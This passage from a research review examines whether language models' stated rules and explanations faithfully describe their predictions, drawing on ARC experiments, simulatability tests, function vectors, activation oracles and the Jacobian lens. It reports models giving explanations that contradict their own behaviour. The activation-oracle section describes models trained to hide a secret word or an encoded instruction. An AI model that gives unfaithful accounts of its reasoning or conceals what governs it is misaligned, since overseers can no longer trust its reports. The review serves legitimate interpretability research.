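The researchers then ran each model's programs to see whether they agreed with the model's own answers. They used the 400 training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new puzzles they made by hand. The table gives the average agreement over the five models. The columns for correct programs include only programs that reproduced the demonstrations and the original test output, and are calculated from the counts the researchers report.

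| Use of the rule | ARC-AGI-1, all programs | ARC-AGI-1, correct programs | New puzzles, all programs | New puzzles, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging pairs | 86% | 93% | 61% | 79% |
| Inventing a pair | 73% | 88% | 38% | 69% |
| Finding an input | 77% | 94% | 32% | 70% |

So for newer models too, a rule the model gives in one context often fails to describe what it does in another, especially on unfamiliar puzzles. These figures aren't directly comparable with the match of over 90% in the earlier experiment, because the models, puzzles and tasks all differ, and a program matches only if it gives exactly the same grid, while a human rater can be lenient. None of the three tasks is ordinary prediction, in which the model gets a new input and must produce the output. The figures for judging pairs are also easier to reach by chance, because there are only two possible answers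 and most of the pairs were invalid.

On ARC-AGI-1, a model's correct program agreed with its other answer 99.1% of the time when that answer was right, but only 21.1% of the time when it was wrong. Beger, Yi and Mitchell take this as direct evidence that models often contradict rules they have correctly written down.

The 21.1% agreement rate is low almost by construction, because a fully correct program disagrees with every wrong answer. The remaining agreement comes from programs that passed the check but differed from the intended rule elsewhere. The overall rate at which models disagreed with their own correct programs is more informative. It was 6% to 12% on ARC-AGI-1 and 21% to 31% on the new puzzles, though the estimates for the new puzzles rest on few cases because the models wrote few correct programs for them.

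Those disagreements could have arisen because the model found the same rule both times but made mistakes applying it, or because it found a different rule in the second context. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Models' lower scores on new puzzles are also a reason for caution about Beger's first experiment, which used only ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that has been public since 2023. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. The reasoning models they tested averaged 31% on the new puzzles and 54% on the originals. The new puzzles may be harder, but Mondorf's team could not rule out that some models had trained on the old ones. No one has yet repeated the joint test of rule and grid on puzzles that the models cannot have seen.

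### What one matching grid can show

In the joint experiment, each stated rule came with a single grid, so a match shows that the rule fits one output, which many other rules may also fit.

The results for o3 give an idea of how weak this evidence is. When o3 stated an unintended rule for a text task, its grid was still correct 55% of the time. Now suppose that a model states the intended rule and its grid matches. If it really follows that rule, a match was almost certain. If it follows an unintended rule like those that o3 wrote, there was still about a 55% chance of the same grid. The match therefore raises the odds in favour of the intended rule by a factor of only

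1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8.

Ten matches on independent test grids would raise them by a factor of nearly 400.

Models often succeed on some inputs of a puzzle and fail on others. Mondorf and colleagues gave each puzzle ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. On ConceptARC, the system described in *BDH-CQ* (2026) solved one or two of the three test grids, but not all three, on 52 of the 160 puzzles. Both studies scored only the grids, so some failures may be mistakes in applying a good rule. But a person who saw one correct grid and a sensible rule beside it would expect these models to succeed on far more of the other inputs than they did.

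More test grids help only if the competing rules disagree on them. In one ConceptARC puzzle, several shapes overlap and the solver has to identify the one at the bottom of the pile. Claude picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. A covered shape has fewer visible cells, so it often has the lowest density. The rule fits the demonstrations and gives the correct output for all three test grids, but it would fail on a pile with a solid square at the bottom and a thin, hollow shape on top.

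## How can one check that a stated rule is the one behind the predictions?

Claude's lowest-density rule and the intended rule both gave the right output for all three test grids of the puzzle. To find out which rule a model follows, an experimenter needs inputs on which the candidate rules give different outputs.

### Agreement on discriminating inputs

Agreement is the share of new inputs on which a model's prediction matches the output of its stated rule. High agreement is only weak evidence that the stated rule is behind the predictions if other rules would give the same outputs on those inputs.

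In an invented example, a model sees [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7] and states that the first two entries of a list [A, B, C] both become B+C. The demonstration also fits a rule where both become A+C. The input [3, 4, 7] separates the two rules, because the first two entries become 11 under the stated rule and 10 under the other.

Now suppose that 90 of 100 test lists start with two equal numbers, so the rules differ on only ten. Matching the stated rule on 94 lists would then not be good evidence that the model follows it, because the model could match A+C, which it never stated, on 96. This would happen if its predictions fit both rules on the 90 lists where they agree, the stated rule on four of the other ten, and A+C on the remaining six.

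Occasional random slips would not explain this pattern. A model that followed B+C but slipped on a random 5% of inputs would match the rule on about 95 of the 100 lists, which is close to the observed 94. But the chance that it would slip on six or more of the ten discriminating lists is about three in a million. A weighted mixture of the two rules might instead produce the split of four and six. Experimenters should therefore report agreement on the discriminating inputs separately.

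The two rules would differ on about 90% of lists of random digits, so testing on such lists would easily tell them apart. Other rivals are much harder to separate. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model which seems to follow "contains the word 'lizard'" could be following "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. The two rules differ only on strings with "zyrpluk", which no ordinary test would include. Agreement with the model's predictions can therefore show that a stated rule fits them better than the rivals an experimenter has thought of, but it can't rule out every other rule.

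To find rival rules, the experimenter can ask the model for its rule many times, write down obvious shortcuts, or have a computer search for short programs. The experimenter then keeps the candidates that reproduce the demonstrations and looks for inputs on which they disagree. Sherburn and colleagues built their altered strings partly for this purpose. If every demonstration is in lower case, for example, the demonstrations leave open whether the rule "contains the word 'dog'" also covers "DOG", so they needed strings in capitals to settle it. They aimed for a model that came as close to using the intended rule as was feasible, with, for example, at least 90% accuracy on kinds of alteration left out of its training, but they did not require proof that it used that rule.

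### Controls

Even with good test inputs, a match or a mismatch can have causes other than the rule. Five controls deal with the most common ones.

| Control | Mistake that it guards against |
|---|---|
| Compare the stated rule with rivals that fit the demonstrations | Crediting the rule with matches that other rules would also produce |
| Repeat each request several times | Treating random variation as a broken rule |
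| Ask for the rule and the predictions both separately and together | Overlooking the effect of one on the other |
| Run the rule outside the model | Confusing errors in applying the rule with a different rule |
| Test the grader | Counting a vague or misread rule as a match |

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, argues that a single run should not count as definitive evidence about whether an explanation is faithful, because both answers and explanations can vary between runs.

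Repeated samples also show the highest agreement a fixed rule could reach. Such a rule gives one output per input, so it agrees most often when it always gives the model's most common answer. Suppose a model always gives the same answer on half of the inputs, and gives its most common answer 60% of the time on the other half. No fixed rule can then have an agreement above 80%, so a stated rule with 78% would be close to the maximum.

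Whether the model can see its earlier answers can matter even more. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had seven models solve a problem and then revise it so that their answer would change to a given target. Each model then solved its revised problem, either in a fresh prompt or with the earlier conversation in view. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had to revise a word problem about a box of sweets so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26 in a fresh prompt.

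On school mathematics problems, Mistral Small reached the target in 0% of cases with a fresh prompt and in 86% with the conversation in context. Since the conversation contains the target number, the model may simply have repeated it. But including the conversation does not always improve the match. On film reviews, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached the target in 92% of cases with a fresh prompt and in only 54% with the conversation in context.

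A match within one conversation, like the one on ConceptARC, could come from copying, so it needs a second test with separate prompts. With separate prompts, however, the model may settle on a different rule each time. If the rule matches the predictions in both tests, copying and a change of rule are both unlikely. Asking for a rule can also change the behaviour that the rule is meant to describe. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which asking for an explanation made a model's answers less accurate, so the predictions should include some that the model made before it was asked for a rule.

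Running the stated rule as code shows whether the rule is wrong or the model applied a correct rule badly, as long as whoever translates it into code can't see the demonstrations and use them to fix the rule.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

Many explanations are too imprecise to run as code, but a person can still read one and try to predict what the model will do next. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test called counterfactual simulatability. A counterfactual is a new question related to the one the model explained.

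In their opening example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, but GPT-4 answered "no".

The full test has four steps.

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
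2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write related questions, ten for each explanation on the general-knowledge task.
3. Judges decide which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each new question. They drop the questions for which it implies none.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the experimenters count how often its answers match those that the judges inferred.

An explanation's precision is the share of matches, which is the same as agreement but measured only on the questions that the explanation covers. On general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers, the judges could infer an answer to about 59% of the new questions. Precision on these was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. It was higher, between 85% and 93%, when the models had to choose which of two replies people would prefer. Explanations that the models wrote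 before answering were no more precise overall than those they wrote afterwards.

Chen and colleagues also tested their graders. On the general-knowledge questions, two people agreed with each other about as well as GPT-4 agreed with a person (a kappa of 0.50 versus 0.49). On the preference task, people agreed much less (0.27), and the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge, so the higher precision on that task depends on GPT-4's reading of the explanations. They also made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can at least distinguish a normal explanation from one known to be false.

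An explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012), although people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. How sensible a rule sounded was therefore not a useful test of whether to trust it here.

Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation helped. A reader who knows only that a model answered "yes" to one question may guess "yes" to a similar question and often be right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared predictions made with and without the explanation. It used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most drawn from real data on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. In both conditions, five language models saw how each of 18 other models answered the first case in a pair and predicted how it would answer the second.

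The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11% to 37%. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues had both people and language models make predictions before and after seeing explanations, and they also describe the results as positive.

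Part of the gain could come from any sensible explanation of the first answer. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family it went from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for Gemma 3 from 35.0% to 33.2%. The models' own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about those models that the replacements lack. But the replacements, which came from models with no access to the first model's workings, still produced about nine-tenths of the gain.

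The gains also fell well short of what was possible. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly to measure how much its answers varied, and calculated that a perfect predictor would have had a gain of 77.8%. The gain from its explanations was 35.6%, so randomness in its answers accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The swapped case is a discriminating input because the stated principle and the rule "save the women" give opposite answers there, though they give the same answer in the original dilemma. GPT-5.2's answer matched "save the women", which it had not stated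 as its rule.

All these models were answering from general knowledge and not from a rule behind a set of demonstrations, so the percentages may not carry over to inductive tasks. But an experimenter could apply the same method to those tasks by measuring how much better people predict a model's outputs after reading its stated rule than after seeing the demonstrations alone. If they predict no better, the rule gave them no information about the model beyond what they could have worked out from the demonstrations.

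### Finding the change that would alter the answer

A model that can describe its own rule should also be able to identify where that rule changes its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this on sets of cases small enough to check in full. In one set, models used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. The 80 ages and 24 education levels gave 1,920 combinations. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every combination, so they knew exactly where its answers changed.

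One check is to ask a model to edit a case so that its prediction flips. Suppose the model predicts a high income from age 34 upwards, and the case is a 30-year-old. Changing the age to 60 flips the prediction but reveals little about the boundary at 34. Changing it to 32 looks precise but doesn't flip the prediction. Only 34 is both valid, meaning that it flips the prediction, and minimal, meaning that no smaller change would.

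The seven models tested rarely managed both. The table gives averages over the models, and the last column also averages over three sets of cases (income, house prices and heart disease).

| Request | Edits that flipped the prediction (income) | Edits that were exactly minimal (all sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the case so that your prediction flips | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Make the smallest change that flips it | 36.3% | 14.9% |

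When models could make any change, they often made a huge one. When o3 was asked to edit a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the set, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, the models usually made one too small to alter it. No model found the exact minimal edit in more than 32% of cases on any set.

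Mayne, Kearns and colleagues checked two other explanations for the models' failures. The first was that Llama 3.3 70B's boundary moved from run to run, so no edit could be reliably right. They reworded the income question 50 times, and 91.4% of the model's failed edits failed under every wording. The second was that the models couldn't compare distances between cases. In a separate test, o3 picked the closest of four cases every time, though it still failed at the main task.

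The researchers then read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning. The model did not try to predict its own answers and often wrote as if it were explaining some other system. Telling it to predict its own behaviour step by step raised the share of valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

This test is demanding because the model has to search among many possible edits as well as identify where its own answer changes. A model that fails might still have been able to give a rough but useful rule. The result is also compatible with the positive 2026 findings on explanations, which mostly came from cases with broad categories such as "between 40 and 50 years old". An explanation can show that a model treats high blood pressure as a risk without showing the reading at which its answer changes. To check a rule that contains a number, one should therefore test inputs just above and just below the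 stated threshold.

### Activations that trigger a task

Behavioural tests compare a rule with a model's outputs. To find out whether the rule corresponds to something that produces those outputs, researchers have to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. At each position in the text, a language model keeps a long list of these numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Some of the additions come from attention heads, small units that carry information from one position to another.

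After a model reads demonstrations of a task, its activations contain information about the task that researchers can extract and use. Hendel and colleagues (2023) extracted what they called task vectors from the residual stream after a model had read a set of demonstrations. Todd and colleagues (2024) instead built function vectors from attention heads. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) describes their procedure, which can be applied to tasks such as giving a word's opposite.

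1. Give the model many prompts, each with several demonstrations of the task and a new word, and record the average output of every attention head.
2. Shuffle the demonstrations so that they no longer show the task.
3. While the model reads a shuffled prompt, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer. Repeat this for every head.
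4. Choose the small set of heads that raise it most across tasks, and add up their averages for the task in question.

The sum is the function vector. In symbols,

v = Σ ā,

where ā is the average output of a chosen head on the task and the sum runs over the chosen heads. An experimenter can add v to the residual stream while the model reads a prompt with no demonstrations. As *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains, this can trigger the same function in the new context. The model might then answer "cold" after the word "hot", although nothing in the prompt asks for an opposite.

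This is causal evidence that the vector carries information about the task, but the vector is not a stated rule. To learn whether a vector that makes a model form plurals will make it add "s" to "box", an experimenter still has to test the vector on new inputs, just as they would test the model itself. If B+C and A+C each had a vector, both vectors would turn [3, 3, 7] into [10, 10, 7], and an experimenter could tell them apart only with an input for which the two rules give different outputs.

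A person also can't read the rule directly off the vector. One can pass the vector through the model's final layer and see which words score highest, but *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that these words often belong to the task's outputs. For a task about capital cities, they would tend to be the names of cities and not the word "capital". The paper explains this with a simple linear model, in which a task vector contains a weighted sum of the outputs in the demonstrations. On that account, reading the vector recovers a blend of those outputs but no description of the rule.

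A task can also be easy to trigger in a model but hard to read from its activations, or the reverse. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares function vectors, which trigger a task, with the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to activations from earlier layers. On a Gemma 2 model, the function vector for translating English into Spanish scored 0.92 and the logit lens 0.31. For reversing the sentiment of a text, the vector scored 0.36 and the lens 1.00. A model may therefore have a representation that controls its answers even if a search of its activations finds no readable rule.

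Function vectors could also help test a stated rule. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* extends their extraction from demonstrations to other kinds of prompt, which could include a rule in words. An experimenter could build one vector from the demonstrations and another from the model's own stated rule, add each to the same new prompts, and compare the outputs on discriminating inputs. If the outputs differed, the stated rule would not describe well what the model took from the demonstrations. If they matched, the two prompts would at least lead to the same behaviour, though perhaps through different parts of the network.

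### Turning activations into text

Some recent methods try to translate activations directly into sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about the activations of another model. The experimenter records activations v while the first model reads a prompt. They then add them to the oracle's own activations h at marked positions, scaled to the same size:

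h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

A question in ordinary words, such as whether the text is positive, follows the marked positions. The oracles learned from about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations.

The most relevant tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another, the model followed an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier method. These results show that activations can contain unstated information that governs a model's behaviour, and that an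 oracle often fails to find it.

An oracle's answer is also a stated rule, from a different model, and it needs the same checks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the risk that an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that. Given activations from our list example, it could recover [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7], solve the puzzle itself and report B+C, whatever rule the first model was using. The secret-word test largely avoids this, because the word was never in the text.

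To test an oracle on rules inferred from demonstrations, an experimenter could look for two models that see the same demonstrations but follow different rules on inputs where those rules give different answers. An oracle that reads the activations correctly should report B+C for one model and A+C for the other. If it reports B+C for both, it is probably inferring the rule from the text instead of the activations. The main tests by Karvonen and colleagues concerned secrets and the effects of fine-tuning, so they don't show how well an oracle would do at this.

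Natural language autoencoders also describe activations in words. One part of an autoencoder compresses the input, and another rebuilds it from the compressed form, which in this case is text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a model receives an activation vector and a request to describe its content in two or three snippets. If the vector can be rebuilt from a description, the description must contain much of the same information. But a good reconstruction would not show that every claim in the description is true, or that the model being studied used the information to choose its answer.

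### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced a method that comes closer to linking reports with reasoning. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls it the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either at once or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation hₗ changes the model's final activations, and averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix Jₗ. The lens then scores every word in the vocabulary:

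lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ)),

where W is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into scores for words, norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The paper presents evidence that such representations also matter for reasoning. When these were suppressed, a model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning that it did not write down.

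To test the link between reports and behaviour more directly, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. The lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in those conversations, and removing the corresponding representations largely reversed the improvement. The researchers take this as evidence that a model uses the same representations to report and to reason silently.

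If that is right in general, a stated rule may often come from the same source as the prediction. Researchers can also use the lens to test a particular rule, by swapping the strengths of two words in an activation and leaving the rest unchanged. Suppose a model labels strings by whether they contain "lizard". If swapping "lizard" and "frog" changed both the labels and the rule the model states, that would be strong evidence that one representation produces both. If only the stated rule changed, the labels would have to depend on something else.

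This would be much harder for most of the rules in these experiments. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and B+C is a relation between several concepts. A list of words such as "sum", "second" and "third" would not show how they fit together. The lens's readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the network. And because the method looks for what the model is ready to output, it could miss a rule that guides predictions but that the model can't put into words. This may have been the case for GPT-3's string rules.

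### Does the written rule cause the answer?

When a model writes a rule and then an answer, an experimenter can test whether the answer depends on the written rule by changing that rule. Suppose the function is 20x − 13 and the query is x = 15. The experimenter stops the model after it states the rule, changes the rule to 21x − 13 and lets the model continue. If it answers 302, it has followed the written rule. If it still answers 287, the answer came from something else, perhaps the demonstrations still in the prompt.

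Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that such a test should also replace the rule with meaningless text of the same length, because writing anything before the answer gives the model more computation. If the model gives 287 as often after the filler as after its own rule, the content of the rule may not have mattered.

Wang argues that researchers should look for reasoning mainly in the model's changing internal states and treat the written text as only a partial report of them. Wang compares this view with two others: that the written text does the reasoning, and that most gains come from extra computation of whatever kind. In some of the studies Wang cites, researchers could tell from internal states whether an answer would be correct before the model had written out the relevant reasoning. In others, changing a few internal features improved reasoning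 without any written steps. Wang admits that many of these studies did not hold the amount of computation constant, and presents the view as a default that better experiments could overturn.

The best argument against this view starts from exceptions that Wang accepts. If a separate program takes the written steps as its input, as in program induction, the answer has to depend on them. Some tasks are also too complex for a model to complete without writing down intermediate results, and the text is then more informative about what the model is doing. A model may need to write if it finds a rule over several paragraphs and applies it to a long list, but it may not if it sees an obvious pattern in three examples.

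Even if internal states produce the answer, the written rule can still describe it correctly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues reached the same positive conclusion when their predictors read a model's written reasoning instead of the explanation meant for users. That result shows that the text helps to predict behaviour, which could be true whether or not the text caused the answer.

The editing test can mislead in both directions. A model that answers 302 after the change can follow a rule in front of it, but it might use a different one when it predicts directly. A model that still answers 287 may have worked out 20x − 13 internally and used it for both the rule and the answer, in which case its original statement was accurate even though changing the words had no effect. To distinguish this case from one in which the model guessed the rule afterwards, an experimenter would have to check whether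 the model's direct predictions match 20x − 13 on inputs where other plausible functions give different values.
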